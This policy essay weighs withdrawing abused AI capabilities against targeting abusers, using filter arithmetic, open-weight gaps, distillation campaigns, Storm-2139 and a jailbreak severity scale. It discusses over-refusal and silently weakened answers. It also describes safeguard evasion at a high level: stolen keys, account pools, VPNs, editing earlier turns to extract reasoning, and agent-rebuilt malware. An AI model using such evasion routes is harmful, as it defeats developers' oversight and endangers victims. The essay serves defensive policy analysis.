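How much it helps to make abusers work harder also depends on who does most of the harm. Suppose 900 casual abusers make one picture each and 100 determined ones make 50 each, for a total of 5,900 pictures. After the developer withdraws the tool, one in ten of the casual abusers and nine in ten of the determined ones continue elsewhere. The number of abusers falls by 82%, from 1,000 to 180, but the number of pictures falls by only 22%, to 4,590. Withdrawal would still protect hundreds of women from a classmate or coworker who acted on impulse. It would help much less if the same pattern held for cyberattacks or fraud, where a few skilled groups can do most of the damage.

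### How long before an open model can do it?

The best replacement for a withdrawn text or code capability is usually an open-weight model. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, argues that developers can't practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because they can run open models without restrictions. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026), he calls the safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and recommends focusing on the harm that misuse later causes.

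Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A publicly available closed model had first reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer gap for cybersecurity alone.

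A developer that withdraws a new ability from a leading closed model may therefore delay attackers by several months, which can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair software. If the ability is already a year old, though, an open model can probably provide it, and withdrawal mostly inconveniences honest customers. These gaps between open and closed models are averages over many tasks, so an open model could match closed models on one dangerous task and be far behind on another.

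In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was far behind the strongest models on the hardest cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network without human help. The network had no active defenders, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

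### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to withdraw a capability from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage that rewarded the model for completing tasks successfully. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

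Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained with the security data left in. In each task, the model received a program's source code, the program itself and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Within three attempts, the version with the security data succeeded in 90.5% of tasks and the released model in 81%.

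The removal therefore doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but eliminated only about a tenth of its successes. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3% on the same test, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that a competing open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. An attacker could recover about half of the lost performance by downloading DeepSeek's model.

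Much of the model's hacking skill seems to come from learning to program well, which would explain why removing the obvious hacking material from its training data had a limited effect. Moonshot could probably have reduced the skill further by removing more coding data, but the model would then have been less useful to programmers. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, attackers could also try to train it on the missing material.

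Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid making open models more dangerous than the closed models already available, and it said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders need open models, for example to check old software that rarely gets a security review. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't repeat the comparison without the version Moonshot kept. It is still unusually useful because few developers publish figures for what a removal achieved. A matching figure for how much worse the model became at repairing flaws would help show whether the removal was worth it.

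### Ten million requests, one thousand of them malicious

When misuse is rare, even an excellent filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a tool receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and its filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter stops 990 malicious requests but also blocks 99,990 legitimate ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

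The table shows how the result changes with the false positive rate, if the classifier still catches 99% of malicious requests.

| Response | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with 1% false positives | 990 | 99,990 | 101 |
| Filter with 0.38% false positives | 990 | about 38,000 | 38 |
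| Filter with 0.05% false positives | 990 | about 5,000 | 5 |
| Full withdrawal | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |

Whether blocking 101 legitimate requests is too many for each malicious one stopped depends on what people asked for. Losing 101 birthday cards is worth it to stop a request that would have helped someone attack a hospital, but not to stop one for a rude cartoon. Going from the 1% filter to full withdrawal, however, stops only ten more malicious requests and blocks 9.9 million more legitimate ones. To justify that step, each of those ten would have to do about 990,000 times as much harm as an average legitimate request does good.

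Displacement makes the trade-off worse. If four in five of the people behind the 990 blocked requests get what they want elsewhere, the 1% filter prevents only 198 acts of misuse, and the number of legitimate requests it blocks for each one rises to 505. The example also assumes that attackers don't learn from failure. Members of an organized group can share the few requests that get through, so a filter that catches 99% of attempts today may catch far fewer next week.

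The lower false positive rates in the table come from real systems. In January 2025, Anthropic reported that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which guard mainly against questions about dangerous weapons, cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* system had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Both refusal figures probably include some correct refusals, but they show that a developer can greatly reduce the burden on honest users without withdrawing anything.

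Not every model has had such a favorable balance. *OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2025) tested 32 models with harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Models that refused more of the toxic requests generally refused more of these harmless ones too. Most of those models are now obsolete, and the questions were deliberately difficult, so the results are a poor guide to how often users meet mistaken refusals today. But they do show why a developer should publish refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for stopping misuse.

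### Who loses access?

A low average rate of mistaken refusals can still mean a heavy loss for a few people, because the refusals aren't spread evenly across users. If the 0.05% filter blocks 5,000 legitimate requests, few will be about everyday topics like cooking. Suppose 4,000 of them come from security engineers, who make 20,000 requests in total. The engineers lose one request in five, while almost nobody else notices the filter.

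Restrictions are especially likely to affect defenders because their work looks so much like an attack. After the government lifted its June order against Fable 5, Moussouris wrote that the shutdown had inconvenienced Chinese AI developers but "did not slow them down," and that the remaining restrictions were still slowing defenders. She didn't measure either effect, but a company's defenders may be able to use only the tools their employer has approved.

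Researchers lose in a similar way. Someone developing an antidote may need a model to predict which molecules are poisonous, and a filter that hides the most toxic ones also hides the ones the antidote has to counteract. Writers and artists have a different problem, because they depict terrible things without doing them. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a language model that isn't allowed to write about violence at all, and so can't help with a novel that contains a murder.

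Approval programs can restore some of these uses. Anderljung and Hazell suggest one for researchers who need to see toxic compounds. A university laboratory with a safety officer should get approval fairly easily. A volunteer who repairs free software may have the same skill and an equally good reason, but no employer to vouch for them. A novelist may not know what to apply for. Organized abusers can share the work of forging an application. A program that relies on institutional credentials will therefore exclude some harmless people more reliably than it excludes a well-prepared group of abusers.

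### Should developers tell users about a restriction?

Both ordinary users and attackers can work around a restriction more easily if they know it exists. Anderljung and Hazell point out that targeted measures often work best when the developer keeps their details, and sometimes even their existence, secret. They compare this to speed cameras, which catch fewer drivers who know where the cameras are. A group that gets a clear refusal learns at once that its wording failed and can try another.

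In September 2025, ChatGPT users objected when they noticed that OpenAI was moving some emotional conversations from the model they had chosen to a different one without telling them in the chat. OpenAI had said weeks earlier that it planned to handle sensitive conversations this way. After the complaints, an OpenAI executive explained that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. OpenAI meant to protect users, but people who paid for one model could reasonably expect to know when they were talking to another.

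Secrecy is most harmful when a restricted answer looks like a normal one. Suppose an engineer asks a model to check a hospital's software, and the developer has configured the model to hold back on security questions without saying so. The model reports no serious flaws. The engineer would have turned to another tool after a refusal, but this answer may persuade them that the software is safe. Hidden restrictions also deprive the developer of complaints, one of the main ways it learns that a filter is blocking the wrong people.

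The speed camera comparison supports a narrower kind of secrecy. Drivers don't know where every camera is, but they know the speed limit and get a letter when they are fined. A developer can keep secret how its classifier recognizes an attack and still tell users which kinds of request it restricts and when it has given them a weaker answer. This disclosure will help attackers a little, but an organized group can discover most hidden restrictions anyway by sending the same question to several models and comparing the answers, which an honest user has no reason to do.

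## Can developers act against the abusers instead?

Developers can often find organized abusers and cut them off without taking the capability from anyone else, but bans alone rarely keep a determined group away. Three Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 of copying Claude were soon back, at least two of them on a much larger scale. Enforcement works better when the developer can expose the people behind the accounts or make what they take less useful. But it requires the developer to keep records on all users, and it sometimes punishes the wrong people.

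### From a stored request to a lawsuit

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators first detect suspicious activity, then investigate it, work out who is behind it, ban the accounts, strengthen the safeguards and share what they learned.

All of this depends on records. An investigator can't see that five accounts sent the same prompt last Tuesday unless the developer kept those prompts, along with the accounts' payment details and internet addresses. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists abuse of these agreements among the ways state-linked researchers evaded the company's controls. Short retention periods have a similar weakness. Fable 5's is 30 days, and if the image tool followed the same rule, its log would never hold two pictures from a forum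 member who made one every five weeks.

The developer then looks for linked accounts, because a single conversation may look harmless. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fictitious people on a network of dating apps, chatting with at least 25,000 users. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play. No single exchange revealed the deception or the charges for sending messages, so a filter that checked one exchange at a time would have missed most of the operation.

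Suppose the developer of the image tool looks for three signs that accounts are working together: a shared payment method, matching hours of activity and near-identical prompts. Each sign appears in 80% of the forum's 500 members and in 1% of the other 999,500 users, and the signs are independent.

| Signs needed to flag an account | Forum members flagged | Innocent users flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 496 | about 29,700 |
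| At least two | 448 | about 300 |
| All three | 256 | 1 |

Requiring a second sign lets 48 more forum members escape but spares more than 29,000 innocent people. In practice, though, the signs often occur together in innocent users too. Thirty students doing the same assignment in a computer lab may share a billing account and a deadline, and they will send nearly the same prompts.

Someone therefore has to find out who the flagged users are. In the February case, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers through data attached to their requests. It matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. Naming the organization lets Anthropic act against all of its accounts at once. But resellers make users difficult to identify. One account that Anthropic investigated served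 more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The skill behind an attack is no longer a good clue to who is responsible either, since a lone activist with stolen credentials can now run attacks that once needed a team.

Developers can ban abusers easily, but the bans are also easy to get around. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new ones replacing those it banned. Punishment deterred attackers in the earlier model because they lost 80 when punished, whereas an attacker who loses one throwaway account loses almost nothing. For less certain cases, Anderljung and Hazell suggest the milder step of flagging users who consistently produce inappropriate content and adjusting their access.

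Other companies need to know about the abusers too. The dating-app studio used other developers' models to suggest short replies and make profile pictures, so Anthropic passed its findings to those developers. It also told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their store reviews. But shared information can go out of date quickly. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security software and rebuild it until the software no longer recognized it. Sharing can also spread mistakes, because an innocent user loses access to several tools if other companies act on one company's error.

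Finally, the developer can sue the abusers or refer them to the police. It needs a real name for that, or at least enough evidence to persuade a court to help find one, and the defendant must have some reason to fear the court.

### Microsoft sues the Storm-2139 network

In July 2024, Microsoft discovered that outsiders were breaking into its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, according to teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform*. The intruders belonged to a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that they collected customers' login credentials that had been exposed on public sites. They then logged in to the customers' accounts, changed what the AI services would do, and resold access along with instructions for making sexual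 images of celebrities. Some members built the tools, others sold them, and a third group made the images.

The intruders were using accounts that belonged to Microsoft's own customers, so Microsoft could not solve the problem by banning accounts. It revoked the intruders' access and, in December 2024, sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website that the network depended on. The judge unsealed the case in mid-January, according to the law firm Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, and members of the network began guessing in their chat channels whom Microsoft had identified. Some emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' names, personal information and photographs.

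In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad.

Microsoft presented the members' reaction as proof of a "powerful deterrent impact." The messages do suggest that people who had felt anonymous were frightened, which a ban would not have achieved, but they don't show that anyone stopped. Microsoft made its announcement within weeks of the seizure, too early to tell whether the network would re-form. The members also had other services to turn to, and teiss reports evidence that they had targeted those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. A Virginia court also has little power over a defendant in Iran.

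Even so, the lawsuit compares well with withdrawal. Closing the image generator would have taken it from every business that used it, including those whose credentials the network had stolen, while the thieves could have carried on with another company's model. The lawsuit's main weakness was slowness, since Microsoft took about five months to go to court after discovering the abuse.

### The copiers come back

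The best evidence on whether banned groups return comes from companies that copy Claude by distillation. In February, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of doing this. It later found campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including the same three.

In February, Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In July, it counted 12.1 million in 14 days, or about 860,000 a day. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million to more than 23 million between May and July. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges for training.

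The figures clearly show that the February bans failed to keep these companies out, although the totals cover different lengths of time and Anthropic may have become better at recognizing the traffic. Some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's exchanges also came from their customers, whose requests the two companies had secretly forwarded to Claude.

Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A company that has prepared a reserve like this has already planned for bans.

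These accusations come from a competitor, and the three companies named in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the policy site Just Security.

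Anthropic eventually reduced the copying by changing what the copiers could get. Distillers want the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, because it is especially useful for training. Claude now gives a summary instead. A later safeguard stops new accounts on Anthropic's developer interface from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to make the model reveal its full reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes.

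This worked much better than the bans, although the copiers have had little time to adapt, and a 90% cut leaves ten times as much data as a 99% cut. Honest developers also lose the full reasoning and some freedom to edit conversations, so the approach resembles a very narrow withdrawal rather than purely targeted enforcement. Everyone gives up something that matters far more to the copiers than to most other users.

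Safeguards can also drive abusers to other models. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills but gave up because the model's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

Copying affects more than the companies involved because a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu all release open-weight models. No developer can log, ban or verify the people who run these models on their own machines, and Rescorla notes that the least demanding models work on an ordinary laptop. Failing to stop the copiers therefore increases the number of capable models that targeted enforcement can't reach.

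### Hackers and propagandists

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to help run a spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes attacks on roughly 30 organizations, with a handful of the attacks succeeding. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after those attacks had succeeded. This is a general limit of enforcement, since developers usually can't detect abuse until some has happened.

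Banning a group may not stop others from using its methods. It is unclear whether this group returned, but its method did spread. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it used by every type of attacker it investigated, from government spies to individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of it.

Anthropic catches many smaller operations too. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the accounts had used AI for tasks such as writing malware. The analysis covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it can't show what share of attackers escaped detection.

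In October 2026, OpenAI banned the accounts of two groups that were spreading propaganda and gave information to the authorities. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian group that secretly ran a research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and an Iranian group that pitched articles under the names of invented journalists. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

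A ban may take little away from an operation like the Russian one. Its members mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that the group used it to create fake leaked documents, but that local employees produced much of the center's published research themselves. Without ChatGPT, the operators could write their own reports or use another chatbot.

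OpenAI probably did more harm to the operation by describing it in public. The center's employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and they and any editors who trusted the center can now find out. Exposure works well against groups that depend on a false identity. It would do less to the 4chan players who made sexual deepfakes, since publicity was part of what they wanted.

Nobody can yet say whether either group will stay away. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in Russia, so the Russian operators had already used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get in. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that another pro-Russian group had done the same before OpenAI banned it in August. At least one earlier group came back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "recidivism" by a propaganda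 operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

### Approving users in advance

Tiered access is more practical than banning people afterward when one serious misuse could be a disaster.

In biology, a filter may not be enough. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalog of venom toxins from several groups of animals, then a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but some of the same compounds could paralyze people. Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through because it is designed to stop novices from making known biological weapons. A stricter classifier would have blocked the search for painkillers too. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programs for trusted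 users, and noted that other developers had taken similar steps.

Anthropic's restricted model for cybersecurity is Mythos 5, which the company's settlement with the government limits to approved American organizations. A bank or software company with a security department can plausibly qualify, but a foreign hospital can't, however good its reasons. Checking individuals instead of organizations would admit more volunteers but make it easier for an organized group to apply many times.

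The restriction seems to keep copiers out. By September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, while its published counts for five companies' campaigns against its publicly available models add up to about 190 million exchanges. But keeping a model from the public also keeps out nearly everyone with an honest use for it.

Approval also has weaknesses, because neither a genuine credential nor a good record proves that a user should be approved. One virologist who used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it was planning experiments that could help bird flu spread among mammals. The virologist worked at a credible institution, so an employment check would have found nothing wrong. In another case, a criminal who had broken into and extorted two companies claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for properly reporting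 security flaws to them.

Thieves can skip the application process. Storm-2139 used real customers' credentials, and a member of another criminal network ran attacks for about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a victim. If such a key belonged to an approved security firm, the thief would get the firm's privileges, so developers need to keep monitoring approved users. They could also approve specific projects instead of granting people general access. An account approved for checking a hospital's software would then stand out if it began probing a bank's.

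### What honest users give up

A developer can't find a few abusers unless it is able to look at what everyone does. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but investigators had to look at them to learn that.

Some of the people whose data Anthropic saw had never chosen to use Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot passed Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests contained working login details. Another, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analyzing camera footage to track one person. Investigators value this access because it can expose cases like the second, but it could also reveal a journalist's source or a patient's illness. Anthropic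 suggests that early insight into sensitive research could lead to policy action or, in extreme cases, police action.

Identity checks do the most harm to people with good reasons to hide their identity. Anthropic can require identification from accounts that seem to operate from countries such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. An Iranian dissident and an Iranian propagandist may both use a VPN, but the propagandist is more likely to have a convincing fake ID.

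Developers may also ban the wrong customer. When a thief uses a company's API key, the company looks like the attacker, and banning its account would further harm the victim. The developer should cancel the key and contact the owner. Groups could also provoke wrongful bans deliberately, much as strangers apparently got Bangladeshi journalists suspended from Facebook. For example, someone who obtained a rival's key could send obviously criminal requests until the developer closed the rival's account.

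A good appeals process would catch many of these mistakes, but organized groups make one hard to run. If the developer explains exactly which signs led to a ban, the forum learns what to change, but without any explanation the thirty students can't point out that they were doing the same homework. The developer could tell banned users which rule it thinks they broke and roughly when, and have someone who did not make the original decision review their answer. It should do this quickly for businesses, whose products may stop working in the meantime.

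Smaller mistakes can also cost customers money. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's defenses against copying wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may have to pay for a blocked request even when they get no answer. Developers may have a reason to charge copiers for their attempts, but they should refund customers who can show that the block was a mistake.

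### Must a company cut off users it knows are breaking the law?

In copyright law, the Supreme Court largely rejected such a duty on March 25, 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were illegally downloading songs. Over two years, Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices and cut off 32 subscribers for infringing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

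All nine justices voted to reverse, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a company is liable for contributing to someone else's infringement only if it intended the infringement. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a plaintiff can now prove this intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough. According to Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the opinion apparently abandons an older test under which a company could be liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

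The decision immediately affected other providers. On April 6 the Court threw out a $46.7 million verdict against a company in Texas, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026).

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had gone too far. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services from some copyright claims if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that providers would have little reason to seek this protection if they faced no realistic risk of liability. The majority replied that the law offers a defense and doesn't create a duty.

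The Congressional Research Service expects the *Cox* ruling to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for infringement by their users. If people use an image tool to copy cartoon characters, for example, its developer should not be liable for contributing merely because it knew about the copying and kept the tool available. The ruling therefore removes one legal reason both to withdraw a general-purpose capability and to ban the people who abuse it.

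An AI developer is still in a weaker position than Cox. A separate rule, vicarious liability, applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and could supervise the person responsible. The appeals court cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they downloaded, and the Supreme Court did not review that part of the case. A developer that charges for each picture earns money from each infringing one, and it can check every request. An AI model also produces the picture itself, whereas Cox only carried files made by other people, so a copyright owner could argue that the developer is the infringer.

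*Cox* concerns only copyright. It doesn't determine whether a developer is responsible under other laws when users commit fraud, break into computers or make sexual images of real people. A developer that received many credible complaints about such abuse couldn't rely on *Cox* as a defense.

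## When is withdrawal justified even though attackers prompted it?

A developer should withdraw a capability when the likely harm is severe and irreversible and nothing narrower will stop it in time. This holds even if the attackers wanted the withdrawal. The developer can limit what the attackers gain by withdrawing as little as possible, for a limited time, while it pursues them. If the harm is mild or repairable, the developer should usually keep the capability and act against the abusers.

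### The case for withdrawing

Withdrawal is easier to justify when the abuse causes harm that can't be undone. A developer can reopen a tool it closed by mistake, but if it mistakenly leaves the tool open, it can't take back a sexual picture that strangers have already copied.

Suppose a developer receives a report of abuse and needs a week to confirm it. Closing the tool for that week would cost honest users C, and the abuse, if the report is true, would do harm L. Let p be the chance that the report is true and r the share of the harm that someone could later repair. Ignoring the cost of the repairs, closing the tool makes sense if:

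p × L × (1 − r) > C

Irreversible harm justifies closing a tool on much weaker evidence than reversible harm does. Suppose closing the tool would do 100 units of harm, and the reported abuse, if real, would do 1,000. If the abuse is theft and banks can refund nine-tenths of the money, only 100 units of harm would remain, so closing the tool could at best break even. If the abuse is sexual pictures and nobody can repair any of the harm, closing the tool is worthwhile once the chance that the report is true exceeds 10%.

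A second argument for withdrawal is that the people harmed may gain nothing from the tool. The test that Anderljung and Hazell propose adds up everyone's gains and losses, so enough small pleasures can outweigh a few ruined lives. If a million users would each lose one unit of fun when an image tool closes, and 500 women would each lose 1,000 units if it stays open, the total loss is smaller if it stays open. But the women would be harmed for other people's entertainment without having agreed to it or gained anything. Societies accept some trades like this, such as building roads on which somebody will die, but most people who run that risk also use the roads. The argument is strong when honest users would lose only some fun, and much weaker when those users include a hospital's security staff.

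Developers can also often prevent the harm with less effort than anyone else. Anderljung and Hazell say they are in a privileged position to check a system for dangerous abilities before release, although nobody can foresee every misuse. One change by the developer may spare thousands of victims from having to find the pictures, report them and identify whoever made them. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, anyone could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. A developer that releases something so easy to abuse has little right to call a later restriction a concession to attackers.

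A company that would lose money by fixing its product has a financial motive to say "we don't give in to abusers." One way to check its sincerity is to ask whether it would have made the same change if its own testers had found the weakness before anyone organized to abuse it. If so, it should make the change now, even if the attackers celebrate. X could not have defended Grok's bikini edits in January 2026 as a refusal to reward abuse, because no responsible tester would have approved them.

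### The case for keeping the capability

Honest users have done nothing wrong, and their losses can be irreversible too. If a hospital's engineers lose a model for three weeks and miss a flaw it would have found, attackers may get in. C should include such losses, but people easily overlook them because the hospital will never learn what the model would have found, whereas a woman can show legislators the picture someone made of her. Developers and officials therefore hear far more about the harm from keeping a tool than about the harm from withdrawing it.

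*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) says that most people who ask an AI model for security help are defenders, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. It also reports that the leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44% of 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, while every leading closed model did so for less than 16%. Refusals can therefore hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to a model that refuses less.

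Closures that a company calls temporary can also last. People will blame the company if it reopens a feature and abuse returns, but few will complain if the feature stays closed, because most of its users will have found something else. The next group of attackers may conclude from each closure that pressure works.

Pozen objects that free-speech law makes communities bear the burden of the provocateurs who target them. Developers face a similar problem, because someone innocent is harmed whether they keep the capability or withdraw it. The amount of harm on each side therefore matters a great deal. The arguments for keeping a capability are convincing when the harm from abuse is mild or repairable, or when attackers could easily cause it with another tool. They are much less convincing when the developer's tool causes serious and permanent harm that would not otherwise occur. But a developer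 under pressure is a poor judge of how serious the harm is, and so is a government that dislikes the developer.

### Rating a jailbreak from 0 to 4

When the US government lifted its order against Fable 5 on June 30, 2026, Anthropic pointed out that there was no agreed standard for which jailbreaks developers should fix first or when governments should step in. It proposed a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and soon published a fuller draft for cybersecurity. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

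An assessor scores the jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level results that could have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is how many different attacks the same technique works for. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and prompting skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
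- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it if, for example, the developer has no quick fix, or the model has revealed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

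A jailbreak's capability gain depends on when it is scored. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it just before then would have scored highly, because nothing else could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. On Anthropic's evidence, the bypass that led to the June shutdown would also score at or near zero, since much weaker models produced the same exploit demonstration. That may well be right, but Anthropic was a party to that dispute before it helped write the scale.

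In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, took up the idea and proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modeled on the one security teams use for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match the first three parts of Anthropic's draft.

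A common scale would have helped in June, because officials would have had to say what the bypass gave attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic's draft doesn't specify when a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic promises to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It doesn't say whether they would include taking the model offline. If the harm is irreversible, a developer shouldn't wait for the attack to begin before withdrawing the model.

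The draft's four scores also leave out most of what the arguments above depend on, including who the victims are and whether anyone can repair the damage. A jailbreak that helps attackers wipe a game studio's files, which the studio has backed up, could get the same score as one that helps them wipe a hospital's. An assessor could raise the level for the hospital case, but the draft doesn't require it.

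A jailbreak's severity level doesn't depend on how many legitimate users a fix would inconvenience. Anthropic considers defenders earlier, when it decides which requests Fable 5 should refuse. For instance, it prohibits ransomware because ransomware helps attackers far more than defenders, and it allows routine debugging. Leaving users' losses out of the severity level is reasonable for a measure of danger, as long as nobody treats the level as an instruction to withdraw the model.

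Measuring danger against what other tools already offer also works better for some kinds of abuse than for others. A professional hacker will try other tools, so it matters whether another model offers the same help. By that measure, Grok's sexual images would have scored close to zero, because nudification sites were already easy to find. Yet Grok did additional harm by making the pictures free and posting them under the women's own photos. Anthropic designed the scale only for cyber jailbreaks, and developers should change this part before using it for images.

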